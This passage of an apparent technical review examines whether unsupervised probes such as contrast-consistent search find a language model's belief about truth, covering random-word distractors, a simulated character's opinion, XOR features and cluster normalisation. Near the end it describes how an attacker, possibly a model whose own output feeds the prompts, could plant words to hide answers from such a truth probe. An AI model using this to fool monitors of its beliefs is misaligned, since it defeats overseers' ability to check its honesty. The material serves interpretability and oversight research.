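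In an extension of the two-feature model, the accuracy of a probe trained on one pair depends partly on how the features other than truth share the variance. Gradient descent from small weights on a single mirror-image pair moves the probe along that pair's contrast difference, $d_1$. The probe then sorts every other question by the sign of $d_1 \cdot d_i$. Suppose truth accounts for a tenth of the variance, and 100 other independent yes-no features share the rest equally. Their contributions to $d_1 \cdot d_i$ mostly cancel, and the probe gets 86% of the questions right. If a single rival feature accounts for the other nine tenths, it always determines the sign, and the probe gets 50% right.

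Truth has the same share of the variance in both cases. The outcome depends on whether some other single direction is stronger, which also determines whether truth is the top principal component. The two 2022 results are therefore less independent than they look, since a dataset without a strong competing direction would produce both.

### Transfer between datasets

A probe might also succeed by picking up a quirk of one dataset. To check this, Burns and colleagues trained CCS on each dataset and tested it on all the others, including some with different answer words, such as "Positive" and "Negative" instead of "Yes" and "No". On most datasets, probes trained on other datasets did about as well as probes trained on that dataset. Training on Amazon reviews gave an average transfer accuracy of 71.8%, slightly above the 71.2% without transfer. Burns and colleagues speculate that easy tasks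 produce an especially clear difference between right and wrong answers.

Burns and colleagues also tried to separate the feature from the model's outputs. When they added a prefix of absurd questions and answers, such as one saying the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon, UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The top component's accuracy fell only from 78.8% to 76.7%, and CCS's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But a prefix with correct answers had much the same effect on the models, so they acknowledge that the absurd prefix may simply have confused the models.

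Transfer is the paper's best evidence that the feature is general. It rules out quirks of a single dataset, but not features other than truth that work on all ten datasets. For example, a feature for "this answer fits the text above it" would transfer just as well, and it would match truth on nearly all of these questions.

### The pairs or the loss?

Emmons (2023) drew a different lesson from the same table. According to Farquhar and colleagues, he argued that the top component is roughly 97 to 98% as effective as CCS, so contrast pairs and ordinary unsupervised learning may account for much of CCS's performance and the consistency loss for little of it. (The means above give a slightly higher ratio.) If he is right, the success of CCS shows that people wrote pairs of texts whose main remaining difference was whether the answer was correct, and is no evidence that truth has a special logical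 structure.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by counting how often CCS and principal component analysis give the same answer. If two methods are each 90% accurate and their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of questions. Agreement was higher than independence predicts in every combination of model and dataset they examined, which they take as support for Emmons. This support is fairly weak, since any two decent methods will tend to fail on the same hard questions. Their comparison across the layers of the model Chinchilla is stronger evidence, because clustering there did as well as CCS or better with ordinary prompts.

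Schouten and Bloem trained probes on each of the two terms of the CCS loss separately, using five datasets where CCS worked well. The confidence term alone, which favours high-variance directions, gave average accuracies between 81% and 100%. The consistency term alone gave between 60% and 70%. On these datasets, the consistency term, which inspired the method, contributes less than the confidence term, which resembles principal component analysis.

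But they had read the activations at the answer word. When they read them at the full stop, one token later, the results changed on some of the same datasets.

| Dataset | Top component, answer word | Top component, full stop | CCS (median), full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100% | 56% | 92% |
| Cities | 99% | 51% | 98% |
| Spanish–English translations | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Amazon reviews | 94% | 53% | 93% |
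| IMDB reviews | 87% | 87% | 88% |

With activations taken at the full stop, the top principal component has close to chance accuracy on three datasets where CCS exceeds 90%. Finding the direction of greatest variance across contrast pairs is not enough on these datasets, and the consistency term in the CCS loss is the obvious candidate to explain the gap.

The top principal component can follow a feature other than truth even when CCS would reject that feature. Suppose truth puts the two activations of a pair at $+1$ and $-1$, so that the contrast difference is always $\pm 2$ and has a variance of 4. Suppose another feature is $+1.5$ or $-1.5$ independently in each text. Its contrast difference is $-3$, 0 or 3, with a variance of 4.5, so the top component follows it. A confident CCS probe along this second feature would give both texts of a pair the same answer half the time, and its loss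 would be about 0.5, against nearly 0 for truth. The consistency term rules out this feature, but it can't rule out one that flips within each pair as reliably as truth does. We can't tell from Schouten and Bloem's accuracies alone whether something like this happened at the full stop.

### Random probes and twenty perpendicular ones

Burns and colleagues compared CCS with the models' own answers and with a supervised probe, but not with an untrained probe. Roger's *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023) added that comparison by measuring the accuracy of CCS probes at their random starting weights. It used UnifiedQA and GPT-J, and only datasets on which a supervised probe reached 90% accuracy. On some easy datasets, the untrained probes averaged 75%.

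Part of the reason is that the scoring takes the better of the two readings of a probe, so no probe can fall below 50%. On a test set of 400 questions, though, that would lift pure guessing only to about 52%. The rest has to come from the activations, and under simple assumptions one can work backwards from it to the salience of truth. Let $s$ be truth's share of the variance, and let the remainder lie either in one rival or in very many weak, independent directions. A random direction then has an average accuracy of

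$$\frac12 + \frac1\pi \arctan\sqrt{\frac{s}{1-s}}$$

A 10% share of the variance gives 60% accuracy, and 75% accuracy corresponds to a 50% share. (This is an illustrative calculation, not one of Roger's results.) If truth accounts for half the variance, no other feature can account for more. So truth was probably at least as salient as any other feature on Roger's easiest datasets. His finding therefore counts in favour of salience, even though it makes CCS less impressive. A CCS co-author said something similar in reply to the post, and doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. They also noted that going from 75% to 95% accuracy still removes four-fifths of the errors.

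Roger then asked whether the probe that CCS finds is the only good one. He trained probes one after another for 20 rounds, requiring each new probe's direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly over the rounds. On UnifiedQA, the first probe scored 92% and the second 91%. He concluded that there are at least 20 candidates for the model's beliefs, and that picking the right one could be hard.

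However, these probes mostly give the same answers, so they are not rivals in the sense that the animal feature or a random word is. If one probe is wrong on 8% of questions and another on 9%, they agree on at least 83%. The author's reply similarly objected that many directions may produce the same clustering. A commenter's example and Roger's simplified version of it show how. If all true statements are at $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$ and all false ones at $(-1, -1, \dots, -1)$, each coordinate alone separates them perfectly. The coordinates are perpendicular, yet there is only one feature. Roger's follow-up fits this reading, since both CCS and supervised probes dropped to about 50% accuracy when he removed the direction between the average true and average false activations.

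Perpendicular probes that agree on these questions could still disagree on harder ones, and the experiment doesn't show whether they do. However, runs with different seeds produced roughly the same direction.

Roger also checked the loss. A probe that outputs 0.4 for every text has a CCS loss of 0.2, and on new questions trained probes sometimes did worse than that. They often assigned a high probability of truth to both "Yes" and "No", or a low one to both. Accuracy held up because the answer depends only on which output is larger. Without AdamW's weight decay, the loss on new questions became much worse and accuracy somewhat worse. The author replied that accuracy matters more than loss, and that one can add the questions of interest to the unlabelled training set. That is a reasonable defence of the method's usefulness, but it means giving up the idea that the probe has found something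 that behaves like a probability of truth.

### Curated true and false statements

Marks and Tegmark illustrated the salience claim in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They took simple, unambiguous statements, for example about which country a city is in, and plotted a model's activations for them along the leading principal components. The true and false statements formed visibly separate groups, although principal component analysis had no access to the labels.

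The number comparisons, cities and translations in the table above come from these lists. Schouten and Bloem applied principal component analysis to contrast differences rather than to single statements, so their results don't test the plots directly, but they do suggest how far the pattern extends. The top component separates true from false almost perfectly on all three lists at the answer word, but on only one at the full stop. Because of how people construct contrast pairs, Schouten and Bloem expect the feature that distinguishes the two texts to be among the first components, especially at the answer word.

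Roger had seen a related effect in GPT-J. When he added "That's right!" after the answer, CCS on the last layer got much worse, while a supervised probe did not. A linear probe could still read information about the answer, but CCS no longer found it.

Bürger and colleagues (2024) found that models encode truth and polarity (whether a statement affirms or denies something) together in a subspace of more than one dimension, and Schouten and Bloem replicated this. A list of only affirmative statements can therefore show one clean truth direction that a list mixing affirmative and negated statements would not.

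### Datasets without a strong rival

PCA will pick out a feature other than truth only if that feature varies from question to question and shows strongly in the contrast differences. The 2022 benchmarks contain few such features. When a prompt asks whether a film review is positive or negative, that is the only yes-no question it raises, and the label answers it. Balanced labels also help PCA find truth, because they maximize truth's variance. Several later tests kept only datasets on which probes already worked. Roger required 90% accuracy from a supervised probe, and Schouten and Bloem tested the two loss terms on datasets where CCS had done well.

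Truth can be the most salient feature of a dataset, and on easy, balanced, single-topic datasets it often is. That is enough for experiments meant to show that unsupervised methods can work. But these experiments did not sample unselected questions, so they don't show how often truth is the most salient feature among them.

Other choices of data and model gave worse results early on. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argued that consistency alone cannot guarantee that a probe identifies truth. According to Farquhar and colleagues, the paper also reports that CCS sometimes learns features uncorrelated with truth. Farquhar and colleagues themselves tested T5-11B on the topic questions of DBpedia, a model and a dataset from the 2022 paper. With a single wording, every unsupervised method scored around chance. A supervised probe solved the task, so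 a linear probe could read the answer from the activations, but they suggest that the answer was not salient enough for the other methods to pick up.

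## Random words, a character's opinion and prompt wording

The 2022 benchmarks contained few strong features apart from the answer, so they were a weak test of what happens when another strong feature competes with truth. Farquhar and colleagues edited the prompts to create such competition, trained the same kinds of probe on the original and edited prompts, and checked which feature each probe followed. Three experiments each added a rival feature: a random word, a character's stated opinion, or an opinion that the reader has to infer. The fourth only varied the instructions before the questions.

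### Models, methods and seeds

The planted-feature experiments use three datasets from the 2022 paper: IMDb film reviews, BoolQ (yes-no questions about a passage) and DBpedia (topics of short texts). Farquhar and colleagues dropped the other seven, either for legal reasons or because Burns and colleagues had reported poor accuracy on them, so the selection favors CCS. The main model is Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, with activations taken from layer 30 of 80. The other two are T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained further to follow instructions.

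They compared CCS with principal component analysis and with k-means, which sorts the contrast differences into two groups around two centres. They used untrained probes as a lower baseline and logistic regression, trained on the correct answers, as an upper baseline. They ran each method with 50 seeds and reported results for all of them, whereas Burns and colleagues kept only the run with the lowest loss. They set weight decay to zero, so no explicit penalty on large weights helped break the tie. Two CCS runs on the same data differed only in their starting weights.

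The ceiling is less informative than it looks. Farquhar and colleagues give the logistic regression's accuracy on its own training data, with the two activations of each pair joined into one long list. When such a list has more entries than there are examples, a linear probe can usually fit any labelling at all, so a high ceiling need not mean that the model represents the answer. (The supervised result for T5-11B on DBpedia, at the end of the previous section, has the same weakness.)

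### "Banana" or "Shed"

In the first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues split the film reviews at random into two equal halves. After the answer word ("positive" or "negative"), they added a full stop and then "Banana" for one half and "Shed" for the other. Both texts of a contrast pair end in the same word. The probe reads the activation at the last token, which is now the random word.

With the original prompts, all the unsupervised methods on Chinchilla were good at telling positive reviews from negative ones, but their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50% when random words were added. Principal component analysis and k-means sorted the reviews by the random word instead. A substantial number of the 50 CCS seeds also followed the word with 100% accuracy, while the others did not. In a plot of the three leading principal components, the reviews group clearly by word and less clearly by sentiment,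 which suggests that Chinchilla represented both features and the clustering methods picked the stronger one.

The split among CCS seeds resembles the earlier two-feature model, in which the starting weights determine whether a probe finds truth or its rival. In that model, the seeds that miss the rival find truth. Sentiment accuracy was at chance here, though, so the seeds that missed the word seem not to have found sentiment either. One guess is that they combined the two, for instance by putting positive "Banana" reviews and negative "Shed" reviews in one group, which would score 50% on both sentiment and the word.

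DBpedia fits the two-feature model better. Each question there offers two topics as choice 1 and choice 2. On Chinchilla, the correct choice lay along the top principal component and the random word along the second. Principal component analysis and k-means consistently found the correct topic, while some CCS seeds found the topic and others found the word. The random word dominated on film reviews but not on topics, even in the same model, and a different balance between two directions in the activations is enough to explain that.

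### Why the word should have been invisible

Sam Marks, co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, objected in an online discussion of the paper that the first result looked impossible. A probe that outputs 1 for every text ending in "Banana" and 0 for every text ending in "Shed" gives both texts of a pair the same output, but the loss is lowest when the outputs are opposite. The consistency term is $(1+1-1)^2 = 1$ for a "Banana" pair and $(0+0-1)^2 = 1$ for a "Shed" pair. This term alone is five times the total loss of a useless probe that outputs 0.4 for everything. The clustering methods shouldn't detect the word either, because they use the difference between the two activations, which cancels whatever both texts share.

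Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, answered that the probe follows a different feature, the exclusive-or of the added word and the answer label. This feature is 1 when the text ends in "Banana" or has the label "negative", but not both.

| Added word | Answer label | Ends in "Banana"? | Label is "negative"? | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | positive | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Banana | negative | 1 | 1 | 0 |
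| Shed | positive | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shed | negative | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A probe that outputs the last column assigns 1 and 0 to a "Banana" pair, and 0 and 1 to a "Shed" pair. The outputs in each pair add up to one and the smaller is zero, so the loss is zero. The probe answers "positive" to every "Banana" question and "negative" to every "Shed" question. Theorem 1 constructs this probe for the rule "say yes if the word is Banana".

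A linear probe cannot compute the last column from the two columns before it. If the four rows are plotted as the corners of a square, the two 1s sit at opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from the 0s. The probe can get at most three of the four rows right. Shah's explanation therefore requires the model to store the exclusive-or along a separate direction. He said his plots, which are not in the paper, showed such a direction.

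The explanation also changes what salience means for a contrast pair. Write $w$ for the word ($+1$ for "Banana", $-1$ for "Shed"), $l$ for the label ($+1$ for "positive", $-1$ for "negative") and $s$ for the review's actual sentiment. In a simplified model, the activation is

$$A\,w\,e_1 + B\,l\,e_2 + C\,w\,l\,e_3 + D\,s\,l\,e_4$$

with perpendicular directions $e_1$ to $e_4$. The product $w\,l$ is the exclusive-or in plus and minus signs. Subtracting the means removes the label term $B$, and taking the difference within the pair cancels the word term $A$. What remains is

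$$d = 2C\,w\,e_3 + 2D\,s\,e_4$$

The salience of the word "Banana" in the contrast differences depends on $C$, the strength with which the model encodes the word in combination with the label, and not on $A$, the strength with which it encodes the word itself. A feature of the question can therefore dominate the contrast differences even if it is weak in the activations, and the strongest feature in the activations can have no salience in the differences.

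Correctness is also an exclusive-or, the term with $D$, because the sentence "the sentiment of this example is positive" is correct when the review and the label agree. Shah pointed out that this makes a simple repair difficult, since normalising again to remove every combination with the label would also remove the one CCS is meant to find.

### Does a language model store such combinations?

Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, thought it implausible that a model would represent the exclusive-or of features it has no reason to combine. He ran experiments to refute the claim, but the results supported it. He took statements about which country a city is in, together with their negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half and "Bob:" in front of the rest. On activations from layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B, he trained supervised linear probes for whether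 a statement begins with "Alice", whether it contains "not", and the exclusive-or of the two. The exclusive-or probes had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, far above the 75% that a probe can reach without a separate direction for the exclusive-or.

He then subtracted each group's average from the negated and the affirmative statements separately, as CCS does with the two answer words. After that, a linear probe could no longer detect "not", but it could still detect the exclusive-or. He also found the exclusive-or in random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed", the combination at issue in the film reviews.

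Shuffling the weights within LLaMA's layers, which keeps their statistics but destroys what the model has learned, left the names and the word "not" readable, but accuracy on the exclusive-or fell to the 75% baseline. So the exclusive-or is not just a by-product of passing text through a large network.

A few of the probes scored well below 50% on held-out statements, which Marks traced to small lists. If the training set happens to get more of the true statements about India, the test set gets more of the false ones, and a probe that has learned to detect "India" is wrong more often than not. The problem disappeared in a check with 10,000 texts, but a probe at the final word was surprisingly bad at telling whether the previous word was "true" or "false".

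Others in the discussion got mixed results. One person's probes, on a different model and Amazon reviews, reached at most 75% accuracy on the exclusive-or of a name and the review's sentiment. In the much smaller model Pythia-70m, probes beat 75% only at the last layer and at one stage of training. In an experiment with random networks and synthetic inputs, exclusive-ors were readable only when the inputs contained many copies of each feature. Shah had claimed the effect only for the case in the paper, though he guessed that it would recur elsewhere.

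Where the combination exists, it is usually weak. In plots of LLaMA's activations, "not" lay along the first principal component and the name along the third, while their exclusive-or was visible only from about the sixth onwards. A truth probe that Marks trained only on "Alice" statements also worked on "Bob" statements, which also suggests that the combination is weak. Suppose truth has strength $\alpha$ in the activations and its combination with the name has strength $\gamma$. On "Alice" statements the two always agree, so the probe weights both in proportion to their strength and gives a signal of $\alpha^2 + \gamma^2$. On "Bob" statements the combination flips its sign, and the signal is $\alpha^2 - \gamma^2$. If the strengths were equal, this signal would be zero and the probe could only guess. If the combination is half as strong as truth, the signal is 60% of its size on "Alice"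 statements, and every answer is still right.

*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) uses a small trained network to explain how a weighted sum of neuron outputs can compute logical functions that the network never learned. The network has 100 on-off inputs, three of which are on at a time, and a single layer of 1,000 neurons. It was trained only to indicate, for each pair of inputs, whether both are on. After training, nearly every neuron responded to every input, with weights that took only two values. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four classes, and a weighted sum of the four class outputs can reproduce any logical function of the two inputs.

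A probe's weights on the four classes are about 4, −4, 2.7 and −2.7 for one input alone, and 0, 6.7, 6.7 and −13.3 for the exclusive-or. The second set has 2.4 times the Euclidean length of the first, so a penalty on large weights will normally make a probe favour the single input. Newgas notes that the preference can reverse if the penalty is on the sum of the absolute weights. The calculation is approximate and the network is a toy, but the example shows how a network can make exclusive-ors readable without having been trained to compute them.

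This is better news for labelled probes than for CCS. A labelled probe can choose between a strong plain feature and a weak combination, and it will tend to choose the strong one. CCS can't, because mean subtraction and the comparison within pairs remove the strong plain features and leave only combinations with the label. Truth then competes with whatever other combinations the model stores. It lost in the film review test on Chinchilla, although one might expect it to win because the correctness of an answer is useful to a model and the exclusive-or of a label and "Banana" is not.

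### Alice's stated opinion

Farquhar and colleagues concede that a dataset in which every question ends in "Banana" or "Shed" is unlikely to occur by accident. Their second experiment is meant to be more realistic. The prompt introduces Alice as an expert on the sentiment of film reviews and adds, "Everyone agrees with her, and they always copy her answers." The review and Alice's verdict on it follow, with the experimenters choosing at random whether she calls it positive or negative. The prompt then asks for the speaker's own view and ends with the answer label.

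All the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's verdict with high accuracy and failed to predict the sentiment, and the CCS seeds no longer split. Her verdict was the most prominent grouping in the plots, with a visible division by sentiment inside each group. The probes predicted her view throughout Chinchilla's layers, not only at layer 30.

This is unsurprising on Shah's account. The exclusive-or of Alice's verdict and the answer label simply represents whether the final word repeats the one she used. Tracking that should help a model predict text far more than combining a label with "Banana" would.

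It isn't clear that the probes found Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues note that their results fit equally well with a feature that only registers whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" are identical. The experiment can't separate these two readings, because Alice always states her view in the same word that serves as the label. A prompt in which she says that she walked out after twenty minutes would help separate them. A third reading is that the probes follow whatever continuation the text makes likely. The prompt says that everyone copies Alice, so a good predictor of text should expect a speaker to copy her.

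A probe that returns a character's opinion is more worrying than one that detects repeated words. Better prompts or a better method might rule out surface patterns such as repeated words. A character's opinion is a truth-like feature that obeys the same consistency rules as the model's own belief, so adding more consistency rules would not exclude it. Farquhar and colleagues expect this second kind of error to persist in better methods because capable models can simulate other agents, but this experiment provides little evidence for that.

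### An opinion the reader must infer

In the third experiment the prompt doesn't state Alice's opinion on the final question, so there is no word to repeat. The task is DBpedia, with 14 topics such as company, animal and film. The prompt shows three solved examples in which Alice chooses between two topics, then the final question, ending with Alice saying "Choice 1" or "Choice 2". She answers all three examples correctly in the default version, but gets the two about companies wrong in the modified version. The modified text explains that she is an anti-capitalist who avoids saying "Company" and will keep avoiding it.

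Farquhar and colleagues built a test set in which half the texts are about companies, the one topic Alice gets wrong, so her answers are right on exactly half the questions. If only one text in fourteen were about companies, a probe that gave Alice's answers would be right on about 93% of questions and would look like a good truth probe. They also used only the other topics to decide which end of the probe's direction means "correct". A probe that follows truth then scores near 100% on both halves, while a probe that follows Alice scores near 100% on other topics and near 0% on companies.

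On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's answers about companies. The probes did well on the remaining topics, which rules out an ordinary failure of training. Principal component analysis and k-means mostly classified by the correct topic. Farquhar and colleagues argue that the modified prompt still affects these methods, because its plots show four separate clusters that could be divided by topic choice or by Alice's answer. They may be right, but the clustering methods still scored well on this test.

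The two-feature model predicts this contrast if the correct topic had somewhat more variance than Alice's answer. In that case, the 2022 rule of keeping the lowest-loss run out of ten would probably have led CCS to the correct topic here. On the film reviews with random words, the same rule would have made the results worse by selecting the random word more reliably.

It is also unclear which answer was right. The last line of the prompt reports what Alice says, and according to the preceding text she will not say "Company". Read literally, the text in which she picks the wrong topic is therefore the accurate one. A probe that follows Alice could be tracking whether that sentence is true, while the experimenters scored whether the classification is true. The default prompt can't reveal the difference because the two always agree there. The probe is still wrong for someone who wants to know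 what the model believes about the topic. But the prompt is partly at fault because it allows two interpretations of truth, and nothing in the loss selects the intended one.

### Three ordinary ways to ask

The fourth experiment uses TruthfulQA, a set of questions on which people and language models tend to repeat common misconceptions. Farquhar and colleagues attached a true or a false answer to each question at random and asked whether it was true or false. They compared three wordings that a practitioner might plausibly choose:

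- The default wording contains only the question, the answer and the request to judge it.
- The "literal" wording puts an instruction in front, which asks for a literal reading of the question, careful research and no common myths.
- The "professor" wording has the same instruction but attributes it to a Professor Smith.

The instruction comes from the paper that introduced TruthfulQA, where it improved models' written answers. Farquhar and colleagues copied it word for word to avoid inventing a prompt that would produce the effect they were looking for.

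On Chinchilla, the default wording gave the worst accuracy, especially for principal component analysis and k-means. True and false answers formed no visible clusters with the default wording and somewhat clearer ones with the other two. The professor made little difference to this pattern, since the literal wording, which doesn't mention him, also gave better results.

The instruction is the same before every question, so it doesn't add a rival feature that varies between questions, and mean subtraction removes its direct effect. It can influence the probes only by changing how the model processes the text that follows, and that was enough to move the leading directions closer to truth or further from it. So the salience of truth changed even though the questions, answers and model stayed the same.

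Farquhar and colleagues argue that if the methods detected knowledge, an instruction to read questions literally should not matter. But a model that has just read a warning against myths may process the question differently, much as a person would, and its internal verdict on the answer may change along with the probe's accuracy. Testing a reliable supervised probe on new questions with each wording could show whether the wording changed the model's verdict or only the salience of truth. If the supervised accuracy stayed level while the unsupervised accuracy rose, only the salience would have changed. The supervised figures in the paper come from training data, so they can't settle this question.

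Their practical point doesn't depend on this. Somebody has to choose the wording, and the natural way is to pick the one with the best accuracy, which requires labels. Using many wordings at once doesn't remove the problem. When they trained on several templates per dataset, as Burns and colleagues had done, the results hardly changed, with a single template slightly better on some combinations of model and dataset and slightly worse on others.

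### The two T5 models

Farquhar and colleagues repeated all four experiments on the T5 models, and the outcomes differ more than the Chinchilla results alone would suggest.

| Change to the prompt | T5-11B | T5-FLAN-XXL |
|---|---|---|
| Random word | On reviews and passages, similar to Chinchilla at lower accuracy | More resistant; some CCS seeds follow the word |
| Stated opinion | One mention is enough for the methods to follow Alice | Needs several mentions; CCS seeds then split |
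| Implied opinion | About 60% on other topics and much better on companies, with either prompt | High accuracy on all topics, with either prompt |
| Instructions before TruthfulQA | Mostly near chance, whatever the wording | No consistent order; k-means clearly best with the professor |

Farquhar and colleagues varied how often Alice repeats her opinion to T5-FLAN-XXL, from not at all to seven times, by having her add, for example, that she is sure of it or that it's clearly positive. The other two models followed her after a single mention, but T5-FLAN-XXL needed more, and the main results for it use five. They suspect that instruction tuning made its activations more robust. This is the paper's most encouraging finding for anyone who hopes that truth is salient, especially since nearly all the AI systems people use today are instruction-tuned. But it comes from only one model, and that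 model also followed Alice after enough repetition.

When the same model succeeded with the anti-capitalist Alice, the correct choice lay along the top principal component of its activations, but the activations also grouped visibly by whether the text was about a company. Farquhar and colleagues remark that it seems more a matter of luck that the correct choice came out on top. With T5-11B, the CCS probes mostly learned to recognise company texts and couldn't tell the other thirteen topics apart. This happened even with the default prompt, in which Alice is always right. The company feature was an unintended result of making half the texts about companies.

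### Whoever writes the text ranks the features

Together with the algebra above, these experiments show that salience depends on both the model and the texts. A feature's share of the variance depends on how the model encodes it, how often it varies across the questions and what else is in the prompt. Whoever assembles the data controls the last two, and so can determine which feature is most salient, intentionally or not. Mixing questions that begin with "What" and "Why", or data from two sources with different punctuation, might be enough to change which feature is most salient, if the model combines the difference with the answer label.

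Someone might also plant such words on purpose, and the two-feature model gives a rough idea of how much text they would need to control. Suppose truth has strength 1, the planted word has strength 2, and a share $f$ of the questions carry a word, half of them "Banana" and half "Shed". The variance along the word's direction is then $4f$, against 1 for truth, so principal component analysis switches to the word once $f$ exceeds one quarter. The probe's answers then depend on the word for marked questions and on noise for unmarked ones, which have no component in that direction.

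CCS fails in a less visible way. Its confidence term requires a clear answer to every question, and only the truth direction can provide one for unmarked questions, so the probe always gives truth some weight. Its answers to marked questions depend on whether the word or truth contributes more to its output. The word contributes more at the start in about 70% of runs. Early in training, the word's contribution then grows at a rate proportional to $4f$ and truth's at a rate proportional to $1-f$, so the word keeps its lead if $f$ is above roughly one fifth. The resulting probe answers unmarked questions correctly and marked questions by their marks, so testing it only on unmarked questions would not reveal the failure.

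An attacker can use this method to hide an answer more easily than to choose one, at least in the simple model. Whether "Banana" means "yes" or "no" depends on the starting weights, which the attacker doesn't know. To control which it means, the attacker would have to make the word agree with the truth on some questions and disagree with it on the ones that matter. None of these experiments tried this. But the attack requires only influence over the text, not access to the model's weights or the probe, and a model whose own output goes into the prompts would have that influence.

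Farquhar and colleagues recommend their modified prompts as sanity checks for any new method. The check plants a feature that is not knowledge and measures how often the probe returns it. Failing is a serious problem for a method, but passing shows only that it resists the planted features. A model can also have features that nobody planted, such as the company feature in T5-11B.

### Are the planted features too artificial?

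A defender of CCS can object that no one would give a probe reviews that end in "Banana", or say before each question that everyone copies Alice. Real rivals to truth might be weaker, messier and spread over many directions, in which case probes could still find truth. Some results support this. The random word had little effect on T5-FLAN-XXL or on clustering with Chinchilla on DBpedia, and the opinion that had to be inferred misled about half the CCS probes and few of the clustering ones. But realism did not always weaken the effect. With Chinchilla on film reviews, Alice's stated opinion misled the CCS probes more consistently than the less realistic random word did.

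Farquhar and colleagues answer the charge of artificiality in two ways. They agree that future methods may avoid the crudest distractors, but expect features for the beliefs of other people and groups to remain, since such features are useful for predicting text and follow the same rules as the model's own knowledge. They also point to their TruthfulQA experiment, in which they planted no distractor. This is their strongest answer, but it shows only that prompt wording changes how well the methods find truth, not which feature they find when they miss it.

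The same team also looked for a natural case but did not find one. The paper's discussion describes a dataset of claims associated with a particular political stance and with mistaken beliefs, built to test whether CCS would return the beliefs of people who hold that stance. The probes were inconsistent and inaccurate. The team still thought it likely that CCS can return the beliefs of simulated people, but was less confident than before. Canavan and colleagues returned to the question in 2026, using political leaning as the rival to truth and an agreeing character of their own.

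## Removing rival features: cluster normalisation and choice of layer

The activations given to a probe determine which feature is strongest, so one can try changing the activations instead of the loss. Mean subtraction already does this for the answer word. Two other options are to subtract the mean of each group of questions separately, as Laurito and colleagues proposed, and to take the activations from a different layer. Neither requires knowing the correct answers to the questions.

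### How a shared word gets into the difference

As the previous section explained, a random word that ends both texts of a pair can still affect the contrast difference if the model stores the exclusive-or of that word and the answer word. Laurito and colleagues extend this to any function of the two words that the model stores along its own direction. The contrast difference then contains one fixed vector, $\Delta_B$, in every "Banana" pair and another, $\Delta_S$, in every "Shed" pair.

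If each word ends half of the pairs, the average over the whole dataset contains $\tfrac12(\Delta_B + \Delta_S)$. Subtracting it leaves $+\tfrac12(\Delta_B - \Delta_S)$ in the "Banana" pairs and $-\tfrac12(\Delta_B - \Delta_S)$ in the "Shed" pairs, so the random word remains a rival feature. Subtracting each group's own average instead removes $\Delta_B$ from the "Banana" pairs and $\Delta_S$ from the "Shed" pairs.

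### The algorithm

In practice nobody knows which words or features divide the dataset, so cluster normalisation has to find the groups itself:

1. Run the model on both texts of every pair and record the activations at the last token, from one layer.
2. Average the two activations of each pair.
3. Cluster these averages. Laurito and colleagues use HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups of points and doesn't need to know their number in advance, with a minimum of five pairs per cluster.
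4. Within each cluster, subtract the mean of the "Yes" activations from every "Yes" activation and divide by their standard deviation. Do the same for the "No" activations.
5. Train CCS on the result, or take the top principal component of the differences.

The second step is meant to preserve the truth feature. Correctness has opposite signs in the two halves of a pair, so it cancels in the average, while anything the two texts share remains. The clusters should therefore follow shared features such as the random word.

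At test time, Laurito and colleagues go back to ordinary mean subtraction over the whole test set, because a new pair may not belong to any cluster found in training. This makes the test harder, since the rival feature is present again and the probe's output must not depend on it.

### Four groups of questions

The simplified activation model from the film reviews illustrates the repair. The word has strength $A$ in the activations, its combination with the answer label has strength $C$, and correctness has strength $D$. The average of a pair is $+A$ or $-A$ along the word's direction. The table uses $C = 2$ and $D = 1$, and each cell in its last two columns gives the contrast difference along the rival's direction, then along truth's.

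| Last word | Review | Pair average | Difference, one mean for all pairs | Difference, one mean per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | positive | $+A$ | 4, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Banana | negative | $+A$ | 4, −2 | 0, −2 |
| Shed | positive | $-A$ | −4, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Shed | negative | $-A$ | −4, −2 | 0, −2 |

The rival feature has 80% of the variance when a single mean is subtracted from all the activations, but none when a separate mean is subtracted for each word. CCS then gets no gradient along the rival's direction, so the weight there stays at its small random starting value while the weight on truth grows.

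Cluster normalisation would remove truth if the clusters followed the correct answer, which could easily happen in this example. Both texts of a pair contain the same review, and a model that judges whether the label fits the review presumably represents the review's sentiment first. If it does so with strength $E$, the pair average also contains $+E$ for positive reviews and $-E$ for negative ones. When $E$ is large and $A$ is small, the clusters separate positive from negative reviews. The mean difference is then (0, 2) in one cluster and (0, −2) in the other, and subtracting these leaves (4, 0) and (−4, 0), so only the rival feature still varies. If $A$ and $E$ are both large, each row of the table becomes its own cluster, and subtracting the cluster means removes every difference.

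The danger arises whenever a model has answered a question internally before it reaches the answer word, since "the answer is yes" is then a feature of both texts. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on pair averages containing no information about knowledge, which they say seems to hold in practice but may need more study. Their results suggest that sentiment did not determine the clusters in their film reviews.

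Cluster normalisation can also remove part of the truth feature. If 90% of the "Banana" reviews are positive and 90% of the "Shed" reviews are negative, only 36% of truth's variance remains within each cluster, by the class-balance formula given earlier. Very small clusters can lose truth by chance. Five questions with balanced, independent answers all have the same answer one time in 16, and subtracting their mean then removes truth from all five.

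One rival feature remains even when the clustering works perfectly. The model may store a combination of the random word and correctness, which is positive for correct answers in "Banana" pairs and negative for correct answers in "Shed" pairs. Laurito and colleagues point out that their method keeps this term, and they count it as related to knowledge. But a probe that followed only this term would be right on pairs with one word and wrong on pairs with the other, making it 50% accurate overall. The earlier finding that a truth probe trained on "Alice" statements also works on "Bob" statements suggests that such combinations are usually weak.

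### Results with and without the repair

Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues, mainly on Mistral-7B, using activations from layer 24. They trained 50 probes per setting and held out 30% of the data for testing. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

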